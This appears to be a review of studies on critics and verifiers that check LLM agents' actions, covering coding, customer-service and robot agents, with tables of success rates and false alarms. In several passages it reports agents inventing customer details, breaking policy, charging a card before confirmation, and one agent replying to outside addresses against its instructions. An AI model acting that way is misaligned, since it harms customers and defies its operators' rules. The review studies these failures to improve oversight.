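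Whether an agent followed advice was a poor predictor of whether it solved the problem. Qwen3.5-9B resolved only about half of the notes it received about missed requirements and faulty logic, whereas Muse Glimmer-30B rarely edited the code straight away but eventually resolved most of the notes it received. Runs that began with a note about a specific code change did better than expected for every agent. Runs that began with a note about a misread error message did slightly worse than expected for all but the weakest agent, probably because understanding an error does not tell the agent what to change.

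Self-critique, in which the agent's own model serves as the critic, worked better than the trials in the opening section suggest. It raised the DeepSWE scores of Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 6.2 points each. Qwen3.5-9B gained at most 2.7 points from self-critique but at least 12.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol as its critic, probably because a weak critic misses the same errors as the agent. Self-critique adds no new knowledge, so the gains came either from prompting the model to use knowledge it already had or from the extra computation, which the comparison did not control for.

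Opera's simple rules were especially important for these weaker critics. Only about a third of the notes from self-critics reached the agent. The rules discarded nearly half before the audit, mainly because the critics kept raising new problems while a note was still open. Limiting an agent to one open correction is crude, but it prevents a critic that objects too often from giving the agent too much advice at once.

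An agent can also learn from a critic and then work without it, which avoids the critic's false alarms during use. Mei and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on its own successful runs with Opera, rewriting the critic's diagnoses as the agent's reasoning. Without the critic, the model's success rate on software projects absent from the training data rose from 28.7% to 38.9%. Training on a stronger model's runs worked about as well on those projects (39.5%) but cut success on Terminal-Bench from 23.6% to 7.9%, while the model trained on the Opera runs scored 25.8%.

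### Training both the critic and the agent

In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic and then used it to train agents. The agents handle simulated customer-service requests in retail, air travel, telecoms and telehealth, using tools to look up and change records. The critic judges every proposed action before the agent carries it out. If it objects, the agent receives an explanation and can revise the action.

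To train the critic, Saeidi and colleagues had Qwen3-32B attempt 500 retail tasks five times each. A group of language models then labelled every action, checking for invented details, policy violations and wrong tools. These models had access to the customer's full instructions, while the critic learned to predict their labels from the conversation so far. Saeidi and colleagues then trained the agent on successful runs in which the critic had checked each action. They made 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of both the critic and the agent.

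One retail task shows why it helps to check actions in advance. A customer wanted to exchange a camera for one with more zoom and pay the difference by PayPal. The untrained Qwen3-8B immediately made the exchange and charged a credit card before asking for confirmation, by which point it could no longer change the payment method. It failed all four attempts. The trained 8B agent waited for confirmation and a payment method, and succeeded in all four attempts even without the critic.

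The main test of the critics used the untrained Qwen3-32B as the agent throughout. It measured both the chance of success in a single run and the chance that four separate runs of the same task would all succeed. The second measure is more demanding, because an agent with an 80% chance of success on each run would succeed in all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

| Critic | Success in one run | Success in all four runs |
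|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 22.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 24.1% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 17.9% | 6.3% |
| CAST, 4B | 31.8% | 15.9% |
| CAST, 8B | 30.4% | 19.5% |

All three prompted critics made the agent worse, though they were much larger than the trained ones. The trained critics left success in a single run almost unchanged and appear to have made the agent more consistent.

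The evidence for better consistency is weak, however. The averages give each of the four domains equal weight, and nearly all of the 4B critic's gain comes from telehealth, which has only 20 tasks. Success in all four runs rose from 6% to 25% in telehealth and from 8.2% to 10.0% in retail, but fell from 15.2% to 12.0% in air travel and did not change in telecoms. The 8B critic's figures are also doubtful, because the paper gives identical results in all four domains for this critic with Qwen3-32B and with the trained 8B agent, which suggests a copying error.

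#### How often the critics objected

The prompted critics probably did so badly because of false alarms. GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected 46.8% of all the actions it judged and correctly accepted 24.0%. This means 70.8% of the actions were correct, and GPT-4.1 rejected about two-thirds of them. The same calculation gives false-alarm rates of 18% for the 4B critic and 15% for the 8B critic.

The trained critics objected to 33.2% of actions. If their false alarms were as common in those runs, between a third and two-fifths of their objections were wrong. An agent that followed every objection would revise many sound actions, although revising an action does less damage before it is taken than after.

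Saeidi and colleagues report that trained agents are about half as likely as untrained agents to keep an action after the critic objects to it. They present this as an improvement, but it is one only if the critic's advice is usually right. Adding the critic to the trained 4B agent raised its average success rate in a single run from 26.3% to 28.5%, but lowered its rate of success in all four runs from 18.8% to 14.1%. In retail, the largest domain, the number of tasks it completed in all four runs fell from 19 to 11 out of 115. The critic may therefore have helped some runs succeed while making the agent less consistent.

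When the critics did catch a faulty action by Qwen3-32B, their feedback led to a successful correction 82% to 88% of the time. Yet the agent completed hardly any more tasks in a single run, perhaps because many tasks involve several faulty actions or fail for reasons that can't be seen in any single action.

#### Why more checking did not steadily help

Saeidi and colleagues also varied how many times the agent could revise an action after an objection, from two rounds to five. Each extra round increased the number of tokens used but did not always improve consistency. The number of tasks completed four times in a row peaked at a limit of three rounds for Qwen3-32B and four for the trained 4B agent.

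The critic probably resolves the easy cases in the first round or two, so in more of the remaining cases the agent cannot fix the action or the critic is wrong. Another round also gives the agent another chance to abandon a sound action. Wu and colleagues similarly found that repeatedly repairing mathematics answers helped less over time. The small differences between three and four rounds may also be noise, so the results support a low limit on rounds more strongly than any particular number.

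### Catching failures without fixing them

A critic can also judge only the finished result, when the agent can no longer correct it. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested this kind of verifier with six language models on 16 retail customer-service tasks. The study also included a smaller trial with five models on six airline tasks. In each run, the verifier was the same model as the agent. It read at most the last eight messages, cut to 300 characters each, and could not look at the customer database. The benchmark had already used the final state of the database to score the result before the verifier ran.

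| Domain | Wrong results that the verifier rejected | Correct results that the verifier rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 83 of 137 (61%) | 16 of 92 (17%) |
| Airline | 25 of 41 (61%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |

The false-alarm rate in the airline trial is very uncertain. Its 95% interval, based on 17 correct results, runs from about 18% to 67%, and the real uncertainty is larger because the trial ran the same six tasks repeatedly.

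In retail, the share of runs that ended with a wrongly accepted result was 58.3% without the verifier and 21.0% with it. True success rose slightly, from 37.9% without it to 40.2% with it. The verifier cannot have caused this rise, because it ran only after the work was finished and scored.

The verifier made accepted results more trustworthy, but many were still wrong. Agents claimed to have finished 223 of the 229 retail runs, and 41% of those results were correct. The verifier accepted 124 of the 223, of which 76 (61%) were correct. A user would therefore receive 48 wrong results instead of 131, but would also lose 16 correct ones unless someone reviewed the rejections.

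#### What recovery requires

To turn a caught failure into a success, the agent needs to know what went wrong, be able to fix it, and still have the opportunity to do so. A bare rejection provides none of this, and it does not undo what the agent has already done. If the agent refunded the wrong order, rejecting its final report leaves the refund in place. Under the recovery–disruption condition, this verifier has a recovery rate of zero, so its only benefit is stopping people from relying on wrong results.

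Zhang and colleagues also tested an evaluator that could send work back to the agent for repair. Agents with this evaluator had a success rate of 36.2%, slightly below the 37.9% of agents without it, and their average cost per run was twice as high. Results were better with repair for only one of the six models, Claude Haiku, which completed 6 of 13 runs with repair and none of 11 without it. Those samples are small, but they suggest the value of a repair loop depends heavily on the model.

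#### When a verifier is worth using

The verifier cost less than one US cent per run, so its value depends mainly on how much harm a wrong acceptance does. Zhang and colleagues compared it with giving the agent a plan they had written in advance for each task. If each wrong acceptance costs $2, they estimate that the plan is worth $1.97 per run and the verifier $1.53. If it costs $200, the verifier is worth $97 and the plan $35. These estimates average over several assumed values for a completed task. They do not subtract the cost of withholding correct results, so they overstate the verifier's value when a rejection causes delay or requires human review.

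Better agents would also raise the share of the verifier's rejections that are false alarms. Suppose an agent succeeds on 900 of 1,000 tasks and the verifier keeps its retail error rates. The verifier would catch about 61 of the 100 wrong results but also reject about 157 of the 900 correct ones, so most rejections would be false alarms. It could still be worthwhile for large payments if a person reviews each rejection. It would be a poor trigger for automatic repairs, because the agent would mostly be revising correct work.

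Access to the customer database might reduce both kinds of mistake, because the verifier could then compare the agent's claims with the actual orders and refunds.

### Blocking actions that break the rules

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, studied verifiers that block actions before the agent carries them out. Their customer-service tasks, 50 for an airline and 115 for a shop, have rules such as confirming a customer's identity before changing a booking. They compared an agent that acts directly with two that add a planner and a verifier. One verifier checks only for general mistakes, while the other also has explicit safety rules. After a rejection, the agent can revise its action, but the third proposal in a turn goes ahead even if the verifier rejects it.

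The table compares the direct agent with the agent whose verifier has the rules. A compliant success is a completed task with no rule violation at any point.

| Model and domain | Success, direct | Success, with verifier | Compliant success, direct | Compliant success, with verifier | Tokens relative to direct agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8 times |
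| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

The planner and verifier at least doubled the number of tokens without clearly changing the success rate. They raised compliant success by four points for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, but in the other settings with substantial success rates, the agent still broke a rule in almost every task it completed. The extra tokens come from planning as well as verification, so the verifier accounts for less of the increase than the paper's title suggests.

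#### Why so many violations got through

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of rule-breaking proposals by GPT-OSS-20B in retail. That figure is hard to reconcile with their other results for the same model and domain. An audit found invented details in 93.7% of runs, yet they mention only three safety rejections.

The verifier's instructions probably explain much of the gap. They required it to approve any tool that searches for a customer, because an agent needs such tools to establish identity. But the most common violation was searching for an invented customer, such as "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, so the instructions required the verifier to approve a step where violations often occurred.

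Not all of these violations did harm. In the successful camera exchange from CAST, the trained agent also began by searching for a made-up customer, John Doe. When the search found nobody, the agent asked the customer for the real details and completed the exchange correctly. The audit used by Sah and colleagues would still have counted that run as unsafe, so their low rates of compliant success are better evidence that agents invent details than that agents usually harm customers.

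#### Success as agents get more turns

The verifier's effect also depends on how many turns the agent has. The share of airline tasks completed within a given number of turns was as follows.

| Agent | 5 turns | 10 turns | 15 turns | End of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, direct | 16.0% | 22.7% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, with verifier | 9.3% | 20.7% | 22.0% | 23.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, direct | 2.7% | 14.7% | 22.0% | 28.7% |
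| GLM-4-9B, with verifier | 3.3% | 14.0% | 20.7% | 25.3% |

With GPT-OSS-20B, planning and verification slowed the agent at first, but it caught up with the direct agent by the end. A designer who allows only a few turns may therefore see a loss that disappears with a higher limit. With GLM-4-9B, the direct agent finished ahead, but by only five successes in 150 attempts.

But adding turns eventually stops helping. In a separate test on retail tasks, GPT-OSS-20B completed 3.2% of tasks with a limit of 15 turns, 5.2% with 30, and no more than that with higher limits up to 80. These rates are far below the 21% in the main trial, but Sah and colleagues caution against comparing the two. Both tests vary the time agents have, not the length of the tasks, so neither directly shows whether blocking does more harm on longer tasks.

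#### What agents do after a rejection

A higher retry limit would probably have made little difference, since agents that got past a rejection nearly always did so on the next try. Of 2,414 sequences of rejections, over 95% contained only one, and just 28 reached the limit of three in a turn. In those 28 cases, the verifier gave the same reason each time and the agent failed to address it. Only one of those runs succeeded.

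But getting an action approved rarely led to a completed task. Only 6% to 26% of runs with a general rejection succeeded, depending on the model, domain and verifier. Sah and colleagues interpret this as a failure to recover, but the agents were also weak when nothing went wrong. Success rates across the runs with a verifier were as follows:

| What happened during the run | Success rate |
|---|---|
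| No rejection and no tool error | 21.3% |
| Rejection only | 18.7% |
| Tool error only | 13.1% |
| Rejection and tool error | 7.7% |

Runs with only rejections did almost as well as runs without any problems. The large drop came in runs with both a rejection and a tool error, such as an invalid request. These runs may have involved harder tasks, so the table does not prove that the combination caused the failures. The rates also do not measure recovery as defined earlier, because some of these tasks might have succeeded without the verifier.

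One successful run shows how a specific rejection can help. A customer asked for a full refund on a flight, saying the booking was ten hours old. The agent prepared to issue it, but the verifier blocked the action because the record showed that the booking was older and no longer eligible. The verifier also suggested transferring the customer to a person. The agent explained the policy, held to it when the customer insisted, and correctly made the transfer. Sah and colleagues recommend that verifiers suggest a next step like this instead of only rejecting the action.

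One proposed safeguard against invented details is a check in code that allows an identifier only if it appeared in an earlier tool result. Names and postcodes would need a slightly wider rule, since customers often supply them. The check would have stopped the search for John Doe without relying on a model's judgment, and its error message could have specified exactly what the agent needed to ask for.

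## Failure records and reports from deployed products

Trials measure how much a critic helps overall, but they provide little detail about what goes wrong when it doesn't. Records of failed runs provide some of that detail, because they include errors that the critic missed, detected too late, or detected but could not get the agent to fix. These records leave out successful runs, so they are of little use for studying false alarms.

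### What HoloMind still gets wrong

Zhu and colleagues examined 301 checklist items that HoloMind failed to achieve in its household tasks. A language model assigned a cause to each failure based on the execution logs.

| Cause | Share of failed items | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | 46.3% | The robot does not reach the right position or handles an object wrongly |
| Planning | 27.7% | The planners break the task down wrongly or put goals in the wrong order |
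| Memory | 26.0% | The agent never found an object, or its memory returned the wrong information |

Execution errors were the largest group of failures, even though HoloMind's critic checks every step. A critic should be able to detect many of these errors, since an empty gripper or a closed drawer is often visible on camera. Either the critic missed them or the executor could not carry out its advice. The record doesn't show which, because it has no category for the critic's own mistakes.

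Memory errors are harder for a critic to detect. The agent failed to recall an object in 10.7% of failed items and picked the wrong one in 9.7%. These errors were more common than failures to recognise an object, because the simulator labels objects. If the task calls for the blue mug and the memory returns the white one, a critic that relies on the same memory may approve every step of the delivery.

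These shares are approximate. Zhu and colleagues do not report checking the labels against human judgment, and one early mistake can cause several failed items. For example, a robot that never finds the mug will also fail to fill it.

In one failed run, the robot put a book in the wrong place and did not detect the error. When it later tried to pick up a second book, it could no longer interpret the situation. The critic could not find a correction and returned control to the planner, and the task ended there. Replan was probably the right verdict, but it came too late, because a useful new plan had to account for the misplaced first book and the agent's history presumably still listed that goal as complete. The critic had probably passed the placement when it happened, the kind of mistake that MobiAgent's requirement for positive evidence is meant to prevent.

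### A robot that stopped short

The out-of-reach grasp mentioned earlier shows how a missed failure can make the next sub-task impossible. Liu and colleagues recorded it in the task of throwing away three soda cans, in which the robot first drives to the bin to pick it up. The critic approved the approach while the robot was still slightly too far away to grasp the bin. The robot reached for it repeatedly until it ran out of retries, and never picked it up. Each retry repeated only the grasp, so none could correct the robot's position.

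The agent can recover from this kind of error if the critic detects the failed grasp and the replan moves the robot closer. A missed failure often causes the next sub-task to fail, which gives the agent another chance to correct the problem if it has any replans left.

Liu and colleagues judge that missed failures are rarer than false alarms but more serious, though they give no counts. Missed failures are plausibly worse even when the robot recovers. With the limit of three checks assumed earlier, a single false alarm adds one more interval of movement, while a missed failure leads to three failed checks, another planner call and the loss of one of the three available replans. But a critic that keeps raising the same false alarm uses up the same budget of checks and replans.

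Missed failures can also distort an agent's own statistics, because a developer who measures skills by the critic's verdicts will count those failures as successes. Liu and colleagues report that the robot's movement skill succeeded 100% of the time, both in simulation and on a real robot, although their main example of a missed failure is a movement that stopped short. These are hard to reconcile unless "success" meant that the critic approved the movement, or meant something looser than ending close enough to grasp.

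### Steps that succeed but spoil the next one

Sometimes the critic's approval is correct and the task still fails. In another run of the same task, the robot picked up a soda can as instructed, but finished with its arm raised and turned away from the bin. The skill for placing objects had not learned to start from that pose, so it could not bring the can over the opening.

MobiAgent prompts its critic to judge only whether the current sub-task is complete, without requiring any part of the next one. This prevents one source of false alarms, but it leaves no module to check whether the robot is ready to continue. Liu and colleagues suggest having the critic also assess the robot's pose, adding a short movement to reset the arm, or training each skill from more varied starting positions. The last option seems safest because it gives the critic no new reason to reject a correctly completed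 sub-task.

Other failures came from the executor's limits. The robot's two arms sometimes failed to coordinate, and one knocked over a bottle it was meant to grasp. On a real robot, the executor misjudged the position of a clear glass and poured the contents of a bottle onto the table. A critic could easily detect this spill but could not reverse it.

### What the checks cost in time

The table gives the times, in seconds, behind the earlier comparison of MobiAgent's successful runs with those of its main competitor.

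| Task | Competitor, total | MobiAgent, movement | MobiAgent, planner and critic calls | MobiAgent, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 60 | 81 | 98 | 179 |
| Cans | 249 | 334 | 381 | 715 |
| Containers | 525 | 707 | 747 | 1,454 |
| Beer | 538 | 764 | 792 | 1,556 |

Liu and colleagues do not separate the critic's calls from the planner's, so the table does not show how much time the critic alone adds. It does show how much time running the calls in the background could save. Even if the calls added no delay, MobiAgent would still take 34% to 42% longer than its competitor because it moves in smaller stages.

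Whether MobiAgent's extra time is worthwhile depends on how often its faster competitor fails. If a robot can restart a task after each failure, and failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the competitor would need about 5,400 seconds per success on the beer task, where it succeeded in only one of ten trials, compared with about 2,600 for MobiAgent. On the other three tasks, where the competitor succeeded in four to six of ten trials, it would need roughly half of MobiAgent's time or less. But restarting requires someone or something to recognise that the attempt failed, which is part of the critic's job.

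### Failures across four kinds of task

HoloMind and MobiAgent are both household robots, while *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied failures in four other settings: websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. It measured a task's length by the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, so that an agent's wasted steps would not make a task count as long. For example, finding and buying headphones under a price limit takes eight actions.

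One study lengthened tasks that agents could already solve, either by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks together. Success rates fell steeply: on the robot-arm tasks, GPT-5-mini fell from 93% at the shortest length to 7% at the longest, and Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 96% to 4%.

A language model then assigned the failures to seven categories. Four concern what happens during the run: a change in the environment that the agent does not handle, a misunderstood instruction, a planning error, and a mistake whose effects build up over later steps. The other three are false assumptions, information lost from memory, and "catastrophic forgetting", in which the agent ignores a constraint that is still in its context.

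| Setting | Failed runs | Success rate | Planning errors, share of failures | Other main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 582 | 24.1% | 74.9% | Environment 11.3%, memory 6.2% |
| Operating systems | 1,282 | 40.3% | 36.7% | Instructions 25.9%, environment 17.3%, memory 15.1% |
| Databases | 53 | 36.9% | 79.3% | False assumptions 7.5% |
| Robot arms | 78 | 42.2% | 94.9% | None above 5.1% |

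Planning errors were the most common type in every setting, but their share for robot arms is partly due to the design. The model received the positions of all the objects and wrote the whole plan before the robot moved, so it had little chance to make other kinds of mistakes. HoloMind, which alternates between acting and observing, had far more execution errors than planning errors.

Accumulated mistakes accounted for about one failure in the whole study. Errors may still compound often, because the labels probably identify the mistake that started each failure rather than the mistakes that followed.

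Two people who labelled 40 failed runs agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the language model agreed with one of them more closely than they agreed with each other (0.84). The paper's totals are inconsistent, however. Adding up its figures by setting makes planning errors 51% of all failures, while adding them up by model gives 57%.

### Which failures a critic could have caught

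The study did not test a critic, but its example runs show when each fault became detectable.

| What the agent did | Earliest point of detection | What a critic would need |
|---|---|---|
| Planned to grasp a second cube with a gripper that was already holding one | Before the robot moved | A rule that the gripper must be empty |
| Answered a request for several school statistics with a database query for only one | Before the query ran | The request and the query |
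| Opened a web address that returned an error page, then tried it twice more | After the first attempt | The screen |
| Saved a list of files, saw nothing on the console and answered that there were no files | Before the answer | The saved list |
| Read "126 records found" on a report about products as the number of reviews | Before the answer | A correct understanding of the page |
| Interpreted an ambiguous request about the oldest and lowest-paid clients differently from the answer key | Possibly never | The user's intention |

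Simple code could catch the impossible grasp and the repeated address, but catching the error in the school query takes judgment. The database agent already had a module that ran each query and repaired any that failed, but this query was valid and left out most of what the user wanted. A critic that compared the query with the request would have had a good chance of noticing the omission. A critic might object to either reading of the ambiguous request, so the agent would do better to ask the user.

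These examples do not show what share of the 1,995 failures a critic could have prevented. Wang, Bai and colleagues selected them to illustrate the categories, and say they built some of them from failure patterns already known from other work.

Some failures also have no single faulty step. Wang, Bai and colleagues cite an incident from OpenClaw, an agent system that handles email, in which agents kept storing large attachments until the mail server stopped working. Each action was reasonable by itself, so a critic that judged one action at a time would have approved them all. In another incident, an agent had instructions never to reply to outside addresses, but did so after hundreds of routine messages. A check in code on the recipient's address would have prevented this without relying on any model to keep following the instruction.

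### Google's planning critic

Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) announced a critic for Jules, the company's coding agent. Before Jules runs any code, the critic reviews and refines every plan that does not need a person's approval. Google reports that the critic reduced task failure rates by 9.5% and made planning slightly slower.

Google's announcement about Jules is a few sentences long and gives neither the original failure rate nor the number of tasks. It also doesn't say whether the 9.5% drop in failures is relative or in percentage points. If Jules failed 20% of its tasks before, the new rate would be 18.1% in the first case and 10.5% in the second. Google doesn't define a failed task or describe the comparison either. If it compared results before and after the launch, other changes to Jules could account for some of the difference.

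Because this figure is net, it also doesn't show how often the critic does harm. If Jules alone fails 200 of 1,000 tasks and the reduction is relative, the critic might have rescued 19 tasks and spoiled none, or rescued 100 and spoiled 81. In the second case, reducing the critic's false alarms could save dozens of tasks.

A relative reduction of this size is believable for a critic that sees only plans, because planning errors made up about a quarter of HoloMind's failures and at least half of those in the cross-domain study. Such a critic cannot respond to anything that goes wrong once the code is running.

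### The OpenHands critic

OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, documents its critic in much more detail. The critic estimates the probability that a piece of work will succeed and the probability of each of several specific issues, such as insufficient testing. By default it only displays these scores. Users can turn on a refinement mode, which sends the agent back to review its work if the overall score is below 60% or the probability of any one issue is above 75%. The agent gets up to three rounds by default. This is a refine verdict on finished work, and the system has no replan verdict. OpenHands describes the critic as highly experimental.

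The research behind it deals with ordinary use, where no hidden test shows whether the agent succeeded. Most of the trials in earlier sections avoid this problem. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, used about 152,000 pieces of work from real conversations, each running from a user's request to the agent's message that it had finished. They measured success by code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remained in the version the project finally accepted. They could calculate this for only 4% of the work.

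To learn from the rest, the researchers had the language model o3 label each piece of work for 24 features, such as misunderstanding the user, repeating a failed action or receiving a request to undo a change. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to predict these labels and code survival. The critic produces the labels in about one second, compared with 17 seconds for o3.

#### Results on real use

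The critic's AUROC for predicting code survival was 0.69 on real work it had not seen. A critic trained only on benchmark tasks scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. This is a strong reason for caution about critics tested only on benchmarks. However, survival is an imperfect measure because users sometimes keep faulty code or rewrite good code for other reasons.

An AUROC of 0.69 still leaves many errors. The paper's precision and recall figures imply roughly the following results for 1,000 pieces of work.

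| | Critic predicts success | Critic predicts failure |
|---|---|---|
| Code survived (540) | 470 | 70 |
| Code did not survive (460) | 313 | 147 |

The critic missed about two-thirds of the failures and raised a false alarm on 13% of the successes. At this threshold, the agent could recover from at most about 32% of failures, even if it fixed every one the critic detected. A higher threshold would catch more failures but also interrupt more sound work.

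The individual issues are a weaker basis for intervention. On benchmarks, insufficient testing was associated with a success rate 14 to 21 points lower, but in real use the difference was one point and could easily have been due to chance. In OpenHands' example, an 82% probability of insufficient testing triggers another round of work even though the overall score is a passing 70%. More testing may still be worthwhile, since untested code that users keep can cause trouble later, but the flag does not predict whether they will keep it. A user's request to remove or reverse earlier work was a better sign of failure, with a success rate 13 points lower, but it comes only after the user has found the problem.

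#### Choosing between attempts

Wang, Chen and colleagues also had the critic choose among eight finished attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues. On the 148 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, the critic chose a successful attempt 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for random choice. Across all 500 tasks, the gain was 4.6 points, because the attempts at each of the other 352 tasks either all succeeded or all failed.

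In a second test, the system accepted the first attempt that scored above 0.5. This raised success on the 148 tasks by 17.7 points and took an average of only 1.35 attempts. The result is hard to interpret because the critic trained only on benchmarks also raised success by 12.9 points this way, although it did worse than chance when choosing among eight attempts.

The 24 labels helped the critic work with different agents. Without them, a critic choosing among four attempts gained 7.0 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but lost 8.1 with Claude Opus 4.5. With the labels, it gained 3.9 points with Sonnet and 2.6 with Opus.

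Refinement mode sends the critic's verdict back to the agent. None of these experiments did, so they don't show how often refinement makes good work worse. OpenHands publishes an example script for refinement, but the script uses a weaker model to make several rounds more likely, and it reports no success rates. A randomized trial would measure refinement's effect directly by turning it on for some willing users and not others, then comparing how much of each group's code survives.
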